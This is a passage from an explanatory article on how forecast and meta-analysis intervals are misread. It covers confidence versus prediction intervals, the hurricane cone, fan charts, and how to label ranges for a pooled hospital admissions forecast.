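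One question was how much X a person needs for a 95% chance of a positive payoff. The economists could work out the answer from the usual published statistics.

1. The standard deviation of payoffs was 40.78, and the line explained half of their variance. The standard deviation around the line is therefore 40.78 × √0.5, or about 29.
2. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. The average payoff therefore has to be at least 1.645 × 29, or about 48.
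3. The line starts at 0.32 and rises by 1.001 for each unit, so X has to be about 47.

Seventy-two percent of the economists who saw only those statistics gave an answer below 10. Most thought any small positive amount would be enough, which would be right if payoffs always fell on the line.

Another question was how likely a person who chooses X = 1 is to get a payoff above 0.936, the lower end of the slope's 95% confidence interval (0.936 to 1.067). The correct answer is 51%, because 0.936 is almost exactly in the middle of a very wide range of payoffs, but 60% of the economists put the chance above 80%. They had used an interval for the slope to predict a single payoff.

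Other groups saw data with more variation around the line (a standard deviation of 51), a scatter plot of the data, or both. The table shows the percentage who made each mistake.

| **What the economists saw** | **Needed X put below 10: less variation** | **Needed X put below 10: more variation** | **Chance put above 80%: less variation** | **Chance put above 80%: more variation** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
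| Regression statistics only | 72% | 67% | 60% | 63% |
| Statistics, scatter plot and standard deviation around the line | 61% | 41% | 63% | 49% |
| Scatter plot only | 3% | 7% | 9% | 7% |

With more variation, the amount of X needed rose from 47 to 82, but economists who saw only the statistics answered much as before. A scatter plot helped far more when it replaced the statistics than when it was shown alongside them. Many of the economists who saw only the plot complained that they lacked the information to answer, but as a group they were the most accurate and finished sooner than those who saw only the statistics.

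Seniority and frequent use of regression made no difference among the economists who saw statistics. Specialists did better, with 51% of econometricians and 64% of statisticians counted as correct, compared with 35% overall. There were only 11 statisticians, however. Only 9% of the 3,013 economists contacted completed the survey, and Soyer and Hogarth do not know whether those who took part were better or worse at such questions than the rest.

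Published articles may encourage this habit. Among 111 articles with linear regressions in four leading economics journals, only 9% gave the standard deviation around the regression line and 38% included a scatter plot.

### Doctors, data scientists and faculty

Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023), in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, extended this work to experts in other fields with three preregistered, randomised experiments on medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Everyone in an experiment saw the same findings, but the charts showed the uncertainty of the estimate, the variability of outcomes, or both. Participants then answered questions about the size and importance of the findings.

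Even highly trained experts significantly overestimated treatment effects when charts showed only the uncertainty of the estimate. Those who also saw the uncertainty about outcomes judged the results more accurately. The economists had gained much less from seeing a scatter plot beside their statistics, possibly because readers have to work out the range of outcomes from a scatter plot, whereas a second interval shows it directly.

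Supplying more statistics as text may help less. In *Not a panacea*, 121 medical students read invented abstracts of medical studies. Some abstracts contained only the sample size and a p-value, while others added means and standard deviations, or a standardised effect size. The additions did not eliminate the students' misconceptions. But the students were interpreting p-values, so the result does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding about charts.

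Even a reader familiar with error bars can't tell by looking which kind a chart shows. Hofman and colleagues cite a count of error bars in *Nature Methods* articles from 2012, in which 49% showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% had no explanation, so a scientist who guessed would have been wrong about half the time.

### The hurricane cone

The best-known interval around a forecast is probably the cone on the US National Hurricane Center's maps, which widens from a storm's current position along its expected path. The centre has traditionally made the cone by drawing a circle around each forecast position, large enough to have contained the storm's actual position in two-thirds of recent forecasts, and joining the circles.

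The cone on a hurricane forecast map is a prediction interval for an outcome, the path of the storm's centre, but many people misread it. Some take it for the area that the storm will damage and feel safe just outside it, although wind and flooding can extend far beyond the cone and the centre often leaves it. Others look mainly at the line down the middle. In 2004 the line for Hurricane Charley pointed towards Tampa, but the storm came ashore well to the south, near Punta Gorda, which surprised many residents even though the town was inside the cone. Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007) describe such reactions in *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season*.

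Replacing the cone with a set of possible tracks removes some of these errors but introduces another. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) reports experiments in which people who saw a cone were more likely to think that the storm would grow. People who saw separate tracks expected more damage at a place if one of the lines crossed it. A chart of all ten hospital forecasts could similarly lead a manager to give too much weight to the one model that forecasts exactly 2,000 patients.

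Readers can therefore misunderstand what an interval measures even when the planner has chosen the right one. For example, they might take a range for admissions as a range for the number of beds in use, which also depends on how long patients stay.

### Do wide intervals cost trust?

Some forecasters hesitate to publish a range as wide as 830 to 2,170 patients because it might make them look ignorant. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* notes that scientists are often reluctant to share their uncertainty with decision-makers. It argues that experts owe decision-makers a candid account, but concedes that very hesitant advice can do harm if others' overstated claims displace it.

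Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, found that people often preferred a narrow range that just missed the true value to a much wider one that contained it. This preference makes some sense, because a near miss can be more informative than a range wide enough to contain almost any value. Price and Stone (2004) had people compare two financial advisers who estimated the probability that shares would rise. People tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities, even though that adviser was overconfident, and they took the confidence as a sign of knowledge.

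Other experiments found that adding an interval to a forecast caused little or no loss of trust. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) asked people to make predictions, such as the results of sports matches or the number of COVID-19 deaths by a certain date, and then offered them an adviser's forecast. In 11 of 12 studies, participants were at least as likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it came with a confidence interval as when it came without one, and often more likely. Whether the interval was for 75% or 95% made no difference. Yaniv and Foster's participants, by contrast, chose between a narrow range and a wide one. A planner with no competitors is closer to the situation Gaertig and Simmons studied.

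The wording also affects trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested how people respond to uncertainty about statistics such as unemployment figures, including in a live BBC News article. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) gave Americans predictions of sea-level rise. Adding a best case and a worst case increased trust in the scientists, but the gain disappeared when the text also said that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify.

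That last result is awkward for anyone who forecasts with models that may share an error. The planner can't measure every such error, and she may lose some trust by admitting it. But if she has a record of past errors, she can include much of this uncertainty in the range, which seems to reduce trust less than a general warning does.

The short experiments also don't show what happens when readers see the outcomes. If the linear pool is right, the interval of 1,290 to 1,710 would miss the number of admissions in about 55% of weeks. Managers who read it as a range for the number of patients would notice this within a month or two. In an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), participants repeatedly decided whether to treat roads against ice and then learned the actual temperature. Those given both a predicted temperature and the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the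 forecast more than those given only the predicted temperature.

On balance, the evidence does not justify narrowing an interval to protect trust. Zhang and colleagues found that showing outcome variability beside the uncertainty of the estimate did not, on average, change readers' other impressions of the results. A reader choosing once between two unfamiliar forecasters may well favour the narrower range, but the planner reports to the same managers every week.

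### From treatment effects to pooled forecasts

The economists' first question is closest to the hospital manager's problem. They had to find when a payoff would very probably be above zero, much as he has to find how many beds will very probably be enough. In both cases, the variation around an average is harder to see than the average's precision. Soyer and Hogarth also cite an experiment on forecasting itself, published by Lawrence and Makridakis in 1989, in which people based their ranges on the estimated trend and did not allow correctly for the randomness around it.

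The size of the error in the boulder game may not carry over to pooled forecasts. In the game, the interval for a single slide was about 32 times as wide as the interval for the average. For the ten hospital models, the linear pool's interval is only about three times as wide as the interval for the pooled mean, so readers who allow for some extra variation, as the boulder players did, would come closer to the truth than the players did. For the 1,714 respondents in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the gap between precision and spread is more like the one in the game.

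The boulder players also compared two bars that did not overlap, which made the better boulder look certain to win. A pooled forecast usually has only one bar, so readers won't exaggerate for this reason unless they compare two forecasts or policies.

None of these experiments tested whether readers can tell an interval for one more model's forecast from an interval for the outcome. Confusing the two would matter little for the hospital forecasts, because the intervals are nearly the same (800 to 2,200 patients for an eleventh model and 830 to 2,170 for admissions under the linear pool). It matters much more when forecasts agree closely but share an error, as the polls did before the 2024 election.

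Researchers could run a simple, direct test by giving hospital managers the same ten forecasts with an interval for the pooled mean, for an eleventh model's forecast, for admissions, or for all three. They would ask the managers how many beds they would prepare and how likely those beds were to run out. They could then repeat the exercise over many weeks with real outcomes to see which managers prepared well and which still trusted the forecast.

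## Reporting which interval is meant

Even the people who calculate an interval for a pooled mean often describe it wrongly. Riley and colleagues checked 44 Cochrane reviews that each reported a random-effects meta-analysis, and none correctly interpreted the pooled result as the average of effects that differ between studies. A forecaster can avoid most of this confusion by giving five pieces of information with each range.

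1. Name the quantity that the range should contain, such as the number of patients admitted next week. "Forecast uncertainty" does not name one.
2. List the sources of uncertainty that the range includes and the important ones that it leaves out.
3. Give the level, such as 95%.
4. Say how many models went into the forecast, what weights they had and which method combined them.
5. State how often earlier ranges for the same horizon contained the outcome, or say that no record exists.

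The second step needs the most thought, because no list of omissions can be complete. The hospital planner should name the omissions large enough to change the staffing plan. The main omission from her linear pool is any error that all ten models share, such as missing a norovirus outbreak, unless she adds an allowance for shared error.

The manager has to find staff for the patients who come, so the planner should report the range for admissions first, and it may be the only one he needs. The interval for the pooled mean helps someone decide whether to commission more models. If the planner includes it, she should give it its own label and preferably its own sentence, because a manager who sees two unlabelled ranges after "1,500 patients" may choose the narrower one.

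### Sentences for the hospital forecast

| **Question** | **Sentence** |
|---|---|
| How many patients will come? | "We expect about 1,500 patients next week. The combined forecast of ten models gives a 95% chance that between 830 and 2,170 will come." |
| What would an eleventh model forecast? | "Another model of this kind would probably have a central forecast between 800 and 2,200 patients (95% prediction interval for a new model)." |
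| What would the average be over a great many models like these? | "We estimate that the average forecast of a great many such models would be 1,500 (95% confidence interval for the average: 1,290 to 1,710). The number of patients could easily fall outside this interval." |

A short note under the first sentence can cover the remaining steps: "The range includes ordinary weekly variation and the differences between the models. It does not allow for a mistake that all ten models make. We averaged the models' probabilities with equal weights. Our 95% ranges contained the actual number of admissions in 46 of the past 50 weeks." If the planner has no such record, the last sentence can be "We have not yet checked these ranges against actual admissions."

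By contrast, "The models predict 12.9 to 17.1" gives no units and no level. It is also false, since the ten models' predictions range from 10 to 20. Worst of all, "predict" suggests that the range is for the number of patients. Adding "95% confidence interval" would supply the level without correcting that impression. The range from 12.9 to 17.1 is for the average forecast, so if the manager needs a range for admissions, the planner has to change the numbers as well as the wording: "Between 830 and 2,170 patients will probably come next week (95% range from ten models)."

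A prediction interval can also replace a vague warning. A meta-analysis of 12 trials found that inpatient rehabilitation improved older patients' functioning, with an average odds ratio of 1.36 and a confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.71. Because the trials differed, its authors wrote that "pooled effects should be interpreted with caution", but a doctor can't tell from this how cautious to be. Riley and colleagues calculated a prediction interval of 0.70 to 2.64 for the odds ratio in a new setting, which shows that rehabilitation may not help everywhere even though it helps on average.

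### Plots that show both intervals

The standard chart in meta-analysis is the *forest plot*. Each study has a row with a square at its result and a horizontal line for its confidence interval. A diamond at the bottom marks the pooled mean, and its width shows the confidence interval for that mean.

Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012), in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses*, compare ways of drawing an interval for a new study. Higgins and colleagues added a second, hollow diamond, while Riley and colleagues extended a line from each end of the original diamond. Guddat and colleagues object that diamonds and lines already stand for confidence intervals. They recommend a rectangle in a separate row labelled "95% prediction interval".

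Guddat and colleagues' example uses eight trials of amantadine for preventing influenza. The diamond runs from an odds ratio of 0.22 to 0.53, well below the value of 1 that would mean no effect. The rectangle runs from 0.11 to 1.04. They did not test the three designs on readers, but using different shapes for different quantities takes no extra work.

The hospital planner can draw a similar chart. Each circle below is one model's central forecast.

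```
Patients (hundreds)    8     10    12    14    16    18    20    22

o
Ten forecasts                o     o  o  o  o  o  o  o     o
Admissions              [=======================================]
An eleventh model      [-----------------------------------------]
Mean of many models                   <=====+=====>
```

Plotting the individual forecasts makes it much harder to mistake the bottom interval for the range of the models' forecasts. They should be drawn more faintly than the range for admissions, because some readers give too much weight to a single forecast that matches their worst fear.

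A *fan chart* suits forecasts for several future dates. It surrounds the central forecast with shaded bands, darkest in the middle, that usually widen with time. In the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November, the darkest band of each fan chart should contain the outcome 30 times out of 100, and each further pair of bands adds another 30. For next week's admissions, the linear pool would give a darkest band from about 1,365 to 1,635, a 60% range from 1,200 to 1,800 and a 90% range from 930 to 2,070. The darkest band is narrower than the 95% interval for the pooled mean, although it describes the number of patients rather than the mean. Readers therefore need to know the probability level of each range and the quantity it describes before comparing any two.

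### The share of models above a threshold

A manager with room for 2,000 patients may care less about the ends of a range than about the chance of exceeding that number. Meta-analysts have a similar need when only effects above a certain size matter to patients. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, propose reporting the expected share of comparable studies whose true effect is beyond such a threshold. The calculation uses the same quantities as the prediction interval for a new study:

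t = (threshold − m) / √(τ² + SE²)

The share is the area beyond this value in a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, for k studies.

They applied it to 22 studies of exercise programmes for people with heart failure. On a quality-of-life questionnaire scored from 0 to 105, patients improved by 7.39 points on average, and Siemens and colleagues treated 5 points as the smallest difference that matters. The prediction interval ran from an improvement of 19.95 points to a deterioration of 5.18. Although it extended just past the 5-point threshold for harm, the expected share of settings with relevant harm was only 2.6%. About 65% of settings were expected to see a relevant benefit and about a third no difference that mattered, even though the average improvement exceeded 5 points.

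In the rehabilitation example, the same method implies that about 16% of comparable settings would have a true odds ratio below 1, given the average odds ratio of 1.36 and the prediction interval that Riley and colleagues calculated.

For the ten hospital models, the question becomes how likely an eleventh model is to forecast more than 2,000 patients. The pooled mean is 15, and the standard deviation for a new model, including the error in the mean, is 3.09:

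t = (20 − 15) / 3.09 = 1.62

A t distribution with nine degrees of freedom has 7% of its area above 1.62. A normal distribution would give 5%, because it doesn't account for the uncertainty about how widely models differ.

The 7% is a rough figure because the standard deviation of the hospital models is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 5.4, and repeating the calculation at each end gives shares of 2% and 20%. Siemens and colleagues ran the same check on their own results, using the 95% confidence interval for τ². The share of settings with relevant harm from exercise programmes was 0.1% at one end and 9.1% at the other. They prefer at least ten studies when the question is broad or the studies are small. They also want analysts to choose the threshold before seeing the results, because the choice of threshold can make a share look impressive or trivial.

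The 7% is the chance that another model's central forecast will exceed 2,000, not the chance that more than 2,000 patients will come. The linear pool in the earlier example put the chance of more than 2,000 patients at 7.6%, which is close to 7% only by coincidence. The table shows how this chance changes under assumptions from earlier sections while the 7% stays the same.

| **Assumption about admissions** | **New models forecasting over 2,000** | **Chance of over 2,000 patients** |
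|---|---|---|
| Models' own standard deviation 2, linear pool | 7% | 7.6% |
| The same, with an allowance of 300 patients for shared error | 7% | 14% |
| Models' own standard deviation 4, linear pool | 7% | 15% |
| Models' own standard deviation 4, variances unbiased | 7% | 4% |

Surveys of economists publish both kinds of figure. In July, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) reported the share of forecasters in its survey who expected at least one quarter of falling output in the next four, which was 15%. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) instead asked each forecaster for the probability that US output would fall in a given quarter. The answers averaged 13% for the current quarter and 20 to 22% for each of the next four. Yet the median forecast was for growth of at least 2.1% in each of those quarters. Most of these economists expected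 growth but still saw a real chance of a fall, which a count of their central forecasts would not have shown.

### What published ranges cover

The Bank of England says its fan charts show uncertainty about the outcome, with "outturns expected to lie within the fan on 90 out of 100 occasions". Its forecast comes from a committee and its staff instead of a pool of models, but the note under the chart is a good example for anyone reporting a pooled forecast. In the note, the Bank explains that the fan's width comes from its forecast errors since 2004, except those made during the pandemic. For economic growth, the Bank also specifies which version of the outcome counts, because statisticians revise the first figures.

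Some of the errors reflected in the width arose because the Bank's assumptions did not hold. In *Central reservations*, a speech published by the Bank, Alan Taylor calls its central forecasts "what-if" exercises because they assume particular paths for variables such as interest rates and energy prices. Much of the largest recent error in forecasting inflation, in late 2022, arose because energy prices departed from the assumed path after Russia invaded Ukraine.

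However, the fan does not show whether the risks are greater on the upside or the downside, because the Bank no longer skews it to reflect the committee's judgement. Two scenarios in the November report provide some of this information. The central projection for inflation at the end of 2027 is 4.0%, but inflation would be 5.5% if energy prices rose sharply again and 3.6% if demand weakened.

The Bank's use of scenarios follows a 2024 review of its forecasting by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. According to *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026), the review's recommendations included retiring the fan chart and making more use of scenarios. Bernanke considered fan charts hard to interpret and their methods questionable. Others think they are worth keeping if their width has a clear basis, as it now does at the Bank.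 Publishing both is sensible because fan charts give probabilities, which scenarios usually lack, and scenarios add an explanation of what might happen.

Readers also need to know how reliable the fan charts have been. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found that the Bank of England's past fan charts were relatively well calibrated for inflation but less so for growth. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), published in January, is the first in a new series that examines its past errors. A sentence about past coverage beside the chart would give that evidence to readers who don't open a separate report.

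The bands in the two surveys of forecasters have a different meaning. On its chart of quarterly growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), the ECB shades "one standard deviation around the mean of the individual SPF expectations". If the forecasts are roughly normally distributed, about two-thirds of them fall inside the band. The band shows how much the forecasters disagree and leaves out shocks that none of them foresee. In early 2026, for instance, a sharp contraction in Ireland brought the first estimate of euro area growth to −0.2%, well below what the forecasters had expected.

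In its charts of long-term inflation forecasts, the Philadelphia Fed shades the interquartile range, so about half of the forecasts fall outside the band by design. Both institutions also publish charts of averaged probabilities, which are linear pools and show uncertainty about the outcome.

Disagreement and uncertainty about the outcome can move in opposite directions. The ECB (2026) reported in February that overall uncertainty about inflation two years ahead had fallen because individual forecasters had become more certain, although disagreement between them had risen slightly. Someone who measured uncertainty by the spread of the central forecasts would have concluded that it had risen.

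The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" to mean at least 90%. These judgements may be based on models, statistics or expert opinion, so a "likely range" need not come from a single formula. In its 2013 report, the IPCC called the ranges covering the middle 90% of models' temperature projections "likely", to allow for uncertainty that the models did not represent. If such a range had a 66% chance of containing the real temperature, and the projections and the real temperature were normally distributed around the same centre, the standard deviation for the real temperature would be about 1.7 times that of the projections.

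A reader who doesn't know this convention could easily mistake such a range for a 90% interval for the climate. Janzwood noted in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the IPCC had not updated its framework for such language since 2010, despite criticism that IPCC authors applied it inconsistently. The first draft of the next physical-science report went to expert reviewers in August, according to the IPCC (2026), so its wording is not yet final.

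| **Published range** | **What it refers to** | **Share it should contain** |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, full fan | The outcome | 90% |
| ECB, shaded band for growth | Forecasters' central forecasts | About 68%, if roughly normal |
| Philadelphia Fed, grey band | Forecasters' central forecasts | 50% |
| IPCC, "likely" range | The outcome | At least 66% |

### When the forecasts form two clusters

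Suppose five of the ten hospital models include norovirus and forecast 1,800 patients, while the other five leave it out and forecast 1,200. The pooled mean is still 1,500, and its 95% confidence interval is almost the same as before, from 1,270 to 1,730, but now none of the ten forecasts falls inside it.

A single range for admissions also hides the gap between the models' forecasts. If each model's own standard deviation is 100 patients, the linear pool's 95% interval runs from 1,040 to 1,960, but the pool puts only a 2% chance on 1,400 to 1,600, the region around its mean. Two separate ranges, 1,000 to 1,400 and 1,600 to 2,000, also contain 95% of the probability and are shorter in total. The planner could write: "We expect 1,600 to 2,000 patients if norovirus spreads next week, and 1,000 to 1,400 if it does not."

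She should also say how likely the outbreak is. Five of the ten models include norovirus because their modellers chose to include it, which is not evidence that the chance of an outbreak is 50%. If laboratory reports suggest a 20% chance, she can give the models with norovirus a total weight of 20% and the others 80%. The probability of more than 1,600 patients then falls from 49% to about 20%.

The Bank of England faced a similar choice during the war in Iran. Reuters (2026) reported that the Bank's April forecast replaced the usual single projection with three scenarios, each with different assumptions about energy prices and the economy's response. The November report has a central projection again, with the two alternatives beside it.

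An average can also stay the same when forecasters revise their forecasts in opposite directions. In the ECB's July survey, the average forecast for 2026 inflation stayed at 2.7%. Some forecasters had lowered theirs because energy prices had fallen, and others had raised theirs because the conflict had lasted longer than they expected.

Not every apparent gap between groups of forecasts is real. In its January survey, the ECB asked how much an extension of the EU's carbon market would add to inflation in 2028. The average answer was 0.15 percentage points, but the questionnaire had no option between "around 0.1", which ten respondents chose, and "0.2 to 0.3", which 14 chose. The gap between these two groups may therefore come from the questionnaire. With only ten forecasts, chance alone can also produce apparent clusters. A known difference between the models, such as whether they include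 norovirus, is better evidence of separate groups than the shape of the plot.

### Questions for an unlabelled interval

A reader who finds a range with no explanation can often work out what it refers to.

1. *Does it shrink as the number of models grows?* If the planner went from ten models to forty with the same spread, the interval for the mean would narrow from ±210 patients to ±90. The interval for a new model would narrow only from ±700 to ±600. A range that halves when the number of models quadruples is almost certainly for the mean.
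2. *Do most individual forecasts lie outside it?* For normally distributed forecasts, a 95% interval for the mean leaves out about half of them with ten models, three-quarters with forty and 96% with 1,700. The test is useless for very small groups. With four models or fewer, no forecast can lie outside a 95% interval based on the t distribution, however much the models disagree.
3. *Did the publisher make it by resampling the forecasters?* If so, it shows how much the pooled forecast would change with a different group, as the band in the survey of AI researchers does. "Based on 10,000 simulations" does not settle the matter, because a computer can also produce the linear pool's range for admissions by simulation.
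4. *Does it widen when the models move apart?* A range from quantile averaging may not, even though it refers to the outcome. A range based on past errors won't either, until the new errors enter the record.

If these questions don't settle which interval is meant, the reader can compare the range with the next few outcomes. Suppose the manager receives an unlabelled 95% range every week, and the number of patients falls outside three of the first five. If the ranges were well calibrated for admissions and misses were independent, this would happen in about one in 900 five-week periods. If the planner has been sending the interval for the pooled mean, and the linear pool describes admissions correctly, three or more misses in five weeks are more likely than not.
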